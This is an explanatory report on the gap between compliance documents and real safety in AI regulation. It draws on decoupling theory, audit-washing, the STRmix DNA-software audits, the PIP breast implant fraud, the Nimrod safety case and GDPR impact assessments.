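# Compliance Documents and Actual Safety in AI Regulation

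## What compliance documents are for and how they can fail to describe a system

Compliance documents are written records that an organisation uses to show a regulator, customer or court that its product or conduct meets a set of rules. Makers of aircraft, machinery and medical devices have produced them for decades, and lawmakers have since extended the method to artificial intelligence (AI). Laws on data protection, hiring software and, in the European Union, AI itself require companies and public bodies to assess risks in writing, keep files on how they built and tested a system, or obtain audits and certificates.

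The aim of these duties is operational safety, meaning how far a system in real use avoids the harms that the rules target. A system's file may be complete even though the system is dangerous, or poor even though it is safe. Sociologists, accountants and lawyers studied the gap between documentation and safety long before anyone regulated AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### The main kinds of document

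Five kinds of document appear repeatedly in AI rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it, and a deployer uses it.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The organisation that plans to use or build the system | Its own managers, sometimes a regulator | Whether to go ahead, and with which safeguards |
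| Technical file | The provider | Public authorities, and an outside examiner where the law requires one | Whether the system may go on sale or stay there |
| Instructions for use | The provider | The deployer | Whether the system suits the task, and when a person should overrule it |
| Audit report | An auditor inside or outside the organisation | The client, a regulator, sometimes the public | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the system |
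| Certificate | A certification body | Buyers and authorities | Whether to accept the product without examining it again |

An impact assessment describes the expected effects of a planned activity. The best-known kind is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. A technical file, which the AI Act calls technical documentation, records the design, testing and risk controls of a system that already exists.

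A certificate contains almost none of this detail. Its reader trusts that someone competent examined the file, and that the people who wrote the file had tested the system properly. Information is lost at each step, and a buyer with only the certificate usually cannot tell what is missing.

### Why regulators work from documents

No authority has the staff to watch every system. A written record lets one official examine choices that a team made over several years, long after they were made. It also has the company, which knows the system best, do the work of describing it. The record makes someone answerable, because after an accident an investigator can compare the signed statement with what happened, and a court can punish a false statement.

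Software is harder to inspect because an inspector cannot learn much by looking at it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the features of a system and the organisation around it that make an audit possible, including access to data and a traceable record of decisions. A related idea, "reviewability", combines written documentation with access to system logs. Combining them is sensible because the developer who writes the documentation may describe what the team intended to build, whereas the logs are generated by the running system.

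### Decoupling

The classic explanation for why organisations maintain documents that do not match their work comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many offices, policies and programmes because the surrounding society regards them as proper. Adoption brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the new structure helps with the work. Theorists at the time mostly assumed that organisations ran according to their formal blueprints, although field researchers kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had implemented.

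General rules then conflict with particular tasks. The organisation could refuse the rule and lose support. It could also cut itself off from the outside world, admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform and so concede that the present arrangement is defective. Meyer and Rowan thought each of these was only a partial solution. The stable course is to keep both the structure and the work but loosen the connection between them, which they called decoupling. For compliance documents, decoupling means a lasting gap between an organisation's formal documents and what it or its system does.

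Two parts of Meyer and Rowan's argument matter especially for regulation. First, decoupled organisations avoid inspection or turn it into ceremony, since a real inspection would expose the gap, and data on results tend to disappear, as in their example "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Second, accrediting agencies and government offices help by often accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is steadier and more certain than checking. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff in such organisations often work hard, and informally, to make things turn out well.

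They also expected the gap to appear where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, because survival there depends more on conforming to accepted forms. Survival depends on efficiency when customers can easily judge the output. By that reasoning, the gap is likely for AI systems whose errors are rare, delayed or hard to trace. However, the article illustrates its propositions without testing them.

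In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation does not carry out the measure it has documented. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the measure, but the measure does not produce the intended safety. They considered means-ends decoupling more prevalent and more consequential, and argued that researchers had overlooked it while concentrating on policy-practice decoupling. Pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what they have written down, even where nobody can tell whether it works. On their account, this leads to more complicated internal structures, continual reform and money diverted from the organisation's main purpose.

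The US government's handling of its own AI requirements may be an example of policy-practice decoupling. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a review that used public records and could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The true implementation rate could be higher, because an agency may have met a requirement without publishing anything about it.

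A much more detailed case of means-ends decoupling comes from forensic science. Probabilistic genotyping software compares DNA from a crime scene with a person's profile and calculates how strongly the sample points to that person. A 2020 US standard, ASB 018, sets out how a laboratory should test the software before using it in criminal cases. The tests are meant to find the limits beyond which the laboratory should not rely on the software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five laboratory reports on one such program, STRmix, and concludes that all five could count as compliant. Yet no laboratory had used the errors it observed to rule out using STRmix on any type of DNA sample. The Maryland State Police laboratory recorded false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the program had performed "as expected".

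In casework, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and the estimate strongly affects the result. Two laboratories also left this step out of their tests and gave the program the true number. When New York's laboratory tested with its analysts' own estimates, the analysts had undercounted the contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Jin and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates but does not require them to state what level of error is acceptable.

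Their study shows what the standard permits, but not how common weak audits are. They deliberately read the standard in the most lenient way, and they examined five of the roughly one hundred such reports they estimate exist. Three of the five predate the standard, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it.

### Checking procedures, and symbolic compliance

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related habit in *The Audit Society* (1994). As auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, auditors could not easily judge the quality of the work, so they examined the organisation's quality-control procedures and the records those procedures left. Managers in turn arranged the work to leave the right records. Auditors can therefore give a clean opinion on the procedures without making any finding about outcomes. Maltby, in *There is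 no such thing as audit society*, grants that Power's phrases have been extraordinarily successful but rejects the idea of an audit society. How far Power's description fits a given audit depends on what the auditor examined.

Courts can make the problem worse. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work but leaves much of the detail of compliance open. Personnel professionals supplied that detail through written policies, complaint procedures and diversity programmes. Employers adopted these widely, and judges came to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. The regulated organisations thus helped decide what the law meant. Hetzler, in a review of *Working Law*, quotes Edelman's verdict that the diversity programmes are "little more than cosmetic compliance".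 Albiston (2019), in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, asks under what conditions such structures might be effective, which the theory leaves unanswered.

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms of compliance without changing practice or risk. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and warn that dynamics like those Edelman described "may already be emerging" there. Their caution is warranted, because most of the studies rest on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. The review also reports that the mere prospect of regulation leads companies to hire staff and set up internal policies. At that stage, an observer may find it hard to tell whether the new structures are symbolic or preparation for real changes. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*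 (2026) goes further and proposes that regulatory pressure multiplies symbolic structures without a matching gain in control over systems, though others have yet to test this.

A gap between a document and the system it describes can also arise without bad faith. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, points to unclear mandates, poorly resourced roles and incentives that reward other things. Developers in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) rated the EU's technical documentation as having "negligible" value beyond compliance. People who see documentation that way have little reason to put much thought into it.

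American judges have already faced both possibilities in cases involving DNA software. In *U.S. v. Anderson* the court counted a program's compliance with standards, including those of ASB 018's publisher, in favour of admitting its results. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had covered. Those exclusions are a good argument for documentation, because each judge could hold the laboratory to a limit it had written down.

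### Audit-washing

Outsiders give audits more weight than a company's own account. Goodman and Tréhu (2022), in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, welcomed the growth of AI auditing but warned that "audit" had no settled meaning. It could mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. In audit-washing, an organisation exploits that vagueness by using a weak or ill-defined audit to claim compliance or safety that the audit does not show.

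Goodman and Tréhu recommend settling four matters before anyone relies on an audit.

- Who conducts it? Credibility depends on the auditor's professional standing, independence and access to data.
- What does it cover? An auditor may examine a model alone, or also the staff, incentives and business around it, and may do so before or after release.
- Why is it taking place? Checking compliance with a particular law is a different task from assuring customers that a product works as advertised.
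- How does the auditor work? Without common methods and standards, nobody can compare one result with another.

One example of a reassuring but uninformative review concerns Google. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains outside assessments of its privacy programme. The assessor measures the company against the company's own goals rather than an external standard. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance. During the same period, several courts had ruled against its services, and some of the cases suggested that it had violated federal wiretapping law.

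Outsiders cannot easily tell good audits from bad ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field of algorithmic auditing and found that claims to have passed an audit are difficult to verify. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, consider internal auditing insufficient and prefer external audits, provided that credible standards exist and industry does not write them. The DNA case suggests that these conditions may not be enough, because weak tests could satisfy ASB 018 even though the standard came out of a formal consensus process with rules against domination by any one interest.

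*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws on a survey of audits outside universities, many of which led to sanctions or changes. It gives the example of the UK data protection regulator, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data. In that case, the regulator that established the facts could also impose a penalty.

### Four ways a document can fail

A compliance document can fail its reader in four distinct ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

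A compliance document can be false because its writer lied or made a mistake. Either way, it misleads the reader. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a case in which a company gave outside researchers data with errors serious enough to undermine published academic work. Only evidence from outside the document, such as an independent test or an inspection, will reveal this kind of failure.

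A compliance document can be accurate but answer the wrong question. Google's privacy assessment may have been accurate as a comparison with Google's own goals. The laboratories that gave STRmix the correct number of contributors may have reported their results faithfully, but the courts needed to know how well the analyst and the program perform together. Rechecking each sentence will not reveal this kind of problem. Someone has to ask which harm the rules address and whether the tests are relevant to it.

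A compliance document can become inaccurate when the system changes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes how Facebook's algorithm changed during a 2020 study of political polarisation on the platform, without notice to the researchers. Any software update can cause the same problem. One remedy is to tie each document to a version and test again when the version changes, as New York's DNA laboratory did when it produced separate reports for versions 2.4 and 2.7 of STRmix. Another is post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing data on how a product performs once people are using it.

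Finally, a compliance document can be true while nobody acts on it. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors were independent enough to publish 89 critical pages in July 2020, calling the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged the company to do even that. Goodman and Tréhu write that the whistleblower Frances Haugen's revelations in 2021 renewed criticism of the same shortcomings. Laura Murphy, who had led the audit, maintained that it had produced important tangible results, so it would be unfair to call it useless. Still, better measurement would not have helped here, because the auditors lacked the power to compel change.

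### How much a clean file should reassure: an illustration

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how little a reader may learn from a truthful compliance document.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and that 90% of the unsafe systems and 95% of the safe ones obtain a clean compliance file. Suppose also that a probing test passes the same 95% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones.

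| What the buyer knows | Unsafe systems in the group | Safe systems in the group | Chance that a system in the group is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The system has a clean file | 180 | 760 | 180 ÷ 940, about 19% |
| The system passed the probing test | 40 | 760 | 40 ÷ 800, or 5% |

The clean file barely moves the estimate, because unsafe systems obtain one almost as often as safe systems do. What counts is the ratio between the two pass rates. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

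odds of unsafe after a pass = odds of unsafe before × (pass rate of unsafe systems ÷ pass rate of safe systems).

The odds that a system is unsafe start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. A clean file multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, about 0.95, and a passed test multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, about 0.21. Even five clean files of this quality, each independent of the others, would only lower the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to 16%.

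Even the good test loses value if circumstances change. If later updates make one in ten of the 760 safe systems unsafe, then 116 of the 800 systems that passed (14.5%) are unsafe. Without such updates, one in five systems on the market is still unsafe if providers keep selling the ones that failed, the same share as before the test.

The calculation includes only a file's value as a signal to its reader. Defenders of documentation can fairly object that writing the file may also lead a developer to find and repair a fault. Suppose that writing the files leads developers to fix 50 of the 200 unsafe systems before anyone outside reads them. The share of unsafe systems then falls from 20% to 15%, a gain of five percentage points, compared with the one point that a buyer gains from seeing the finished file.

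## Two precedents in product safety: PIP breast implants and the Nimrod aircraft

A manufacturer that puts the CE mark on a product declares that it meets the European Union's safety requirements. For riskier products, the manufacturer must first undergo a conformity assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a state has designated for this task. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, kept its CE mark for more than seven years while it filled breast implants with a silicone gel that no notified body had approved.

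### What TÜV Rheinland examined

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, describes its work in detail.

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality management system (its written procedures for designing, making and checking its products) in October 1997. It renewed the approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design file. PIP submitted that file on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later. The file listed the filling as a gel from the American manufacturer NuSil.

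Criminal investigators later established that PIP had begun using a different gel in October 2002, the month TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval of PIP's quality system. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that PIP used the cheap, home-made substitute to save money. PIP's paperwork continued to describe the approved gel. It gave auditors a design file, batch records and production instructions that were complete and consistent with one another.

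TÜV Rheinland's auditors never tested an implant. *PIP breast implants* (2023), a statement in TÜV Rheinland's defence, explains that EU law required certification of the quality management system for this type of device. The auditors visited about once a year, with notice. When PIP's employees learned that an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel and deleted purchases of it from PIP's database, so the factory matched its documents for the few days a year when auditors were there.

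Inspectors from the French medicines agency uncovered the fraud when they visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that it had made many implants with a gel other than the one in the CE file. PIP's implants were also rupturing at an abnormal rate. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March 2010. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence, and the court found that he had defrauded TÜV Rheinland, among others.

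The number of women PIP harmed is uncertain. The best official figure counts only people who went to court in one set of cases. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the appeal judges accepted claims from 13,456 women who had, or had once had, the implants. They rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV Rheinland certified. The much larger figure of 400,000 women worldwide comes from a victims' lawyer quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin after a 2018 ruling.

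### The Schmitt ruling and the missing gel

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud became public. Since PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive then in force required of a notified body.

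The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2017, in case C-219/15, and summarised its ruling in *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment* (2017). A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, however, the notified body must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations, which include making sure that the manufacturer follows the approved quality system and, where appropriate, deciding whether the certificate can stand. The judges added that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions under which a user can claim damages from one to national law.

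Under the judgment, a notified body must act on evidence of a problem, but it need not routinely carry out the checks most likely to produce such evidence. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported at the time that the judgment raised more questions than it answered.

The French case depended on purchasing records that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had already checked. The auditors told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had reviewed PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP had removed the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but had not falsified the entries for the approved NuSil gel. Those entries showed that purchases had fallen sharply from 2002 and that PIP had bought none in 2004.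 That year it made about 20,000 of the implants concerned, as many as in the previous three years combined.

The check that would have exposed this is a simple balance:

gel needed = number of implants made × gel in each implant

gel available = stock at the start of the year + purchases during the year

Assuming each implant holds 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes. With no purchases in 2004, all of it would have had to come from stock.

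TÜV Rheinland objected that the real calculation was much harder. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many raw materials PIP bought, including other NuSil silicones, separate the relevant implants from the rest of PIP's output, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that this work made sense only if the auditor already had grounds for suspicion. That reasonably describes how sampling audits work, and the right material is easy to choose in hindsight. Still, the gel was the main content of the product, and the design file named it. Old stock is also an unlikely explanation, because PIP would have needed to start 2004 with as much gel as it had put into three years' worth of implants, although its purchases had been falling since 2002.

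The Cour de cassation agreed with the appeal judges that the discrepancy was an obvious anomaly that warranted an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the substitution, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

The parties also argued about other possible warnings, including the American authorities' refusal to approve PIP's silicone implants in 2000 and reports of ruptures. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had told it of the American decision. It also cited a French government report that put PIP's cumulative rupture rate for 2002 to 2007 at around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers, with a rise only at the end of 2009. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle any of this, because the purchasing records were sufficient. If TÜV Rheinland's figures are right, rupture statistics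 would have revealed a problem about five years later than the purchasing records could have.

### The litigation since 2013

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. The main rulings are these.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Held TÜV Rheinland liable and awarded €3,000 to each claimant |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Reversed the 2013 judgment and found no fault |
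| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in separate claims | Upheld two Toulon judgments of 2017 against TÜV Rheinland |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Held TÜV Rheinland liable in part and rejected many of the claims |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed the fault but reopened the question of damages |
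| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | Ruled again that the certifier could be liable |

The finding of fault has been final since May 2023, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, but the period for which TÜV Rheinland must pay remained open. The Aix judges had held it responsible for every implant with a CE mark from April 2001, although they also found that the fraud began late in 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it at an audit on 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question to the appeal court in Lyon. The answer could affect whether TÜV Rheinland must compensate a woman who received her implants in 2003, after the fraud began but before the auditors should have noticed it.

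The two 2024 rulings agreed on the principle. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise them as holding that the certifier should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have allowed it to detect the defect.

Courts have also begun to award compensation to individual claimants. In Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023), lawyers for 13 women reported awards of between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast* (2024) reports a further judgment of over €10 million for 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Great Britain. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer criticised the judgment. In its company report for 2025, TÜV Rheinland (2026) set aside €216 million for pending court cases and recorded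 a claim of the same size against its insurers. The entry does not break the sum down by case, so the full amount cannot be attributed to PIP.

German courts reached the opposite result under the same EU directive. By TÜV Rheinland's count, they dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. The German judges accepted that a private body with limited powers could not have detected a fraud that involved every level of PIP, while the French judges thought the auditors had the evidence in front of them. *Schmitt* allows both outcomes because it makes the result depend on whether there was evidence of a problem.

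### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Devices Regulation, which it adopted in 2017 and began to apply in May 2021. Several of its provisions directly address what went wrong at PIP.

The regulation as adopted requires a notified body to audit the manufacturer at least once every 12 months and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The notified body must plan the unannounced visits and keep the plan from the manufacturer. During each one, it must test a sample of the products, or of material from the production line, to check that they match the technical documentation. It may also take samples from the market. For devices in the highest risk class, the yearly assessment must include, where appropriate, a check that nobody made on PIP's gel: whether the quantities of materials the manufacturer made or bought match the number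 of finished devices.

These duties now apply even without prior suspicion, a requirement that was the weak point in *Schmitt*. They would probably have caught PIP's fraud. It lasted about seven and a half years, so at least one surprise visit would have fallen within it, though perhaps not until the fifth year. The yearly comparison of quantities could have exposed it much sooner. A manufacturer that has studied the PIP case might also forge purchase records for the approved material. A laboratory test of the product is then the better safeguard, because its result does not depend on the manufacturer's records.

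Notified bodies will not necessarily use their better powers well. The French medical journal Prescrire expected the changes to take several years to have an effect and considered court rulings essential for holding manufacturers and notified bodies to their responsibilities.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The British government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. Much of his review, published in October 2009, concerned a document called the Nimrod Safety Case.

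A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. It lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, describes how it is controlled, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike a certificate, a safety case should let a reader follow the reasoning and find any weak steps. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who build or operate the system.

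The armed forces had little experience with safety cases. The military regime for them began only in 2002, according to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by Risktec, a risk consultancy in the TÜV Rheinland group. By then the Nimrod had been flying for more than thirty years, so its safety case had to be written long after the design was settled. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, wrote it with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000.

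*The Nimrod Review*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "missed the key dangers". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the criticisms of BAE Systems in more detail. The company had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning it had given them no risk category. The two groups overlapped, so the percentages cannot be added together.

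Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around a duct that carried very hot air from the engines, belonged to both groups. Haddon-Cave concluded that such a fire most probably destroyed XV230, after fuel escaped in connection with mid-air refuelling, reached the duct and ignited. BAE Systems maintained that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The criticism of the safety case does not depend on what ignited the fuel, because the safety case identified a hazard that could destroy the aircraft but did not properly assess it.

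### The assumption that the aircraft was already safe

Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Their analysis therefore began with the conclusion it was supposed to test. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe will tend to see a hazard marked "Open" as an unfinished form, rather than as a reason to keep working and perhaps to stop flying until the work is done.

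A long service record provides some evidence of safety, but little about the risk of rare disasters. Statisticians use the rule of thumb that if an event has not occurred in *N* hours of operation, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3 ÷ *N* per hour. If a hypothetical fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain type of fire, its record rules out only rates above about one fire in 100,000 hours. To support a claim of less than one fire in a million hours, the fleet would need about three million hours without one. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, but aircraft age and the armed forces find new uses for them.

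In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Aerossurance lists organisational reasons why such warnings had little effect: pressure to save money, the loss of technical skills, and the reduction of airworthiness management to a part-time duty.

Reviewers did not make up for the weaknesses in BAE Systems' work. According to findings reproduced by Parallel Project Training, when BAE Systems handed over the work at meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave thought the company had deliberately failed to disclose how many hazards were still open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged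 failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to prompt their writers to look for danger. He also said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The "home-grown" principle is the most relevant to the Nimrod's problems, because people who operate and maintain an aircraft are more likely to know where fuel leaks and which parts fail. Risktec was harsher, concluding that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of engineering and operations.

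### Fraud and oversight call for different checks

PIP's file was false, and the purchasing records, a call to the supplier, a surprise visit or a laboratory test could have exposed it. PIP is a case of what Bromley and Powell call policy-practice decoupling, because the factory did not follow its approved procedures.

Surprise visits would have helped much less with the Nimrod. Nobody had hidden the duct, and the aircraft's crews and engineers could look at it at any time. A reader who went through the hazards one by one could have found H73 and asked why it was still open. The safety case needed a reader with the technical knowledge to see why that mattered, the independence to refuse to sign, and no prior belief that the aircraft was safe. The contrast with PIP is incomplete, since the review found that BAE Systems gave its customer a misleading picture of the work at the handover meetings.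 But the company had not documented a different aircraft from the real one, and those who wrote and approved the safety case appear to have believed its conclusion.

PIP is in one respect the closer precedent for AI, because the EU's AI Act uses the same system of CE marks, technical files and, for some products, notified bodies. A provider can replace a model by changing a few lines of configuration, without having to hide barrels of gel as PIP did, so an assessor who reads only the file could easily approve one system while customers use another. To check for this, the assessor could compare the version in the file with the version recorded in the running system's logs, which is the equivalent of comparing gel with implants. Some of the assessors may also be the same. TÜV Rheinland has accreditation for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and holds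 a stake in TÜV AI.Lab, a venture founded in 2023 to work on AI standards and testing.

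## How data protection impact assessments are done in practice

Unlike the Nimrod safety case, a DPIA comes at the start of a project, while the organisation can still change or drop the plan.

### What Articles 35 and 36 require

The European Parliament and Council adopted the GDPR in 2016 as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. Article 35 places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The duty applies when processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of processing always qualify:

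- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them;
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

National data protection authorities publish lists of further kinds of processing that require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Organisations usually begin with a short screening, called a threshold assessment, to find out whether they need a DPIA. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities wrote jointly, give nine criteria for this step and advise carrying out a DPIA when it is unclear whether one is required.

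The assessment itself must contain at least four elements:

1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data the controller will process;
4. the measures that will address those risks, including safeguards and security.

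Suppose a shop wants face recognition cameras to deter theft. To assess necessity, it has to ask whether ordinary cameras or more staff would deter theft with less intrusion. To assess proportionality, it has to weigh the thefts it expects to prevent against the effect on every customer. The risks go well beyond a data leak. The Working Party's list of relevant rights includes freedom of speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination, and even a perfectly secure system could single out innocent customers.

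If the controller has a data protection officer (DPO), an independent adviser on data protection, it must seek the DPO's advice. It must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". After processing begins, it must check where necessary, and at least when the risk changes, that the processing still matches the assessment. An authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to carry out a required DPIA or doing it incorrectly.

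Under Article 36, a controller must consult its data protection authority before it starts processing if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Taken literally, those words could cover every project that needs a DPIA. The Working Party reads them more narrowly, as applying when the risk is still high after the controller's measures. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that deadline by six weeks. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

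On that reading, the controller's own rating decides whether the authority sees the assessment in advance. Many controllers calculate

risk = likelihood × severity.

Suppose a clinic rates the severity and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 4, multiplies the two, and treats a score of 8 or more as high risk. It gives a leak of patient notes a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2, so the score is 8 and it must consult the regulator. If it expects a new access control to reduce the likelihood to 1, the score falls to 4 and it can proceed without consulting. Whether the clinic must consult therefore depends on a one-point difference in its own estimate, which may rely on a control it has not yet built.

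Controllers do not have to publish a DPIA. The Working Party thought that publishing a summary could foster trust, but controllers are required to give the full text only to the authority, and only during prior consultation or on request. Researchers, journalists and the people affected therefore cannot normally compare the assessment with the system. Outside checking tends to happen only when there is a court case or an investigation, as with police facial recognition and Snap's chatbot.

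### What the EDPS found in the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for EU institutions, which must carry out DPIAs under a separate regulation worded almost the same as the GDPR. The EDPS has surveyed the institutions twice and read the DPIAs they submitted, so its findings do not rest only on what the institutions reported about themselves.

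For its first survey, the EDPS (2020) sent a questionnaire in February 2020 and received 40 replies. Most institutions had not yet finished a DPIA, and only four of 39 had finished more than two. The EDPS obtained 17 completed assessments of five to 55 pages and considered five pages too short for a meaningful assessment.

Several of the assessments concerned security cameras at buildings on likely routes of political demonstrations. Almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from protesting, although guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) used that example. One data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal" with no direct effect on anyone's life.

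Some institutions may have made mistakes when screening for whether a full DPIA was needed. One planned to collect information about COVID-19 symptoms among its staff and their households. Its threshold assessment recorded one risk criterion, sensitive data, and institutions generally did a full DPIA when there were at least two. The institution entered "NO" for vulnerable people without giving a reason, but the EDPS pointed out that the households could well include children.

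*EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presented preliminary results from the larger 2024 survey. The EDPS asked each of 72 institutions for the last two DPIAs on which it had decided not to consult the EDPS, or the last ten for the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. It received 79 of a possible 168. The institutions had carried out 242 DPIAs since 2018, but 41 institutions had done one or none, and only three had done more than 20. Eight had a policy of publishing their DPIAs.

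| What the EDPS looked for | Result among the 79 assessments |
|---|---|
| An assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 fell short |
| The minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 lacked it |
| A record of the DPO's input | 45 had one |
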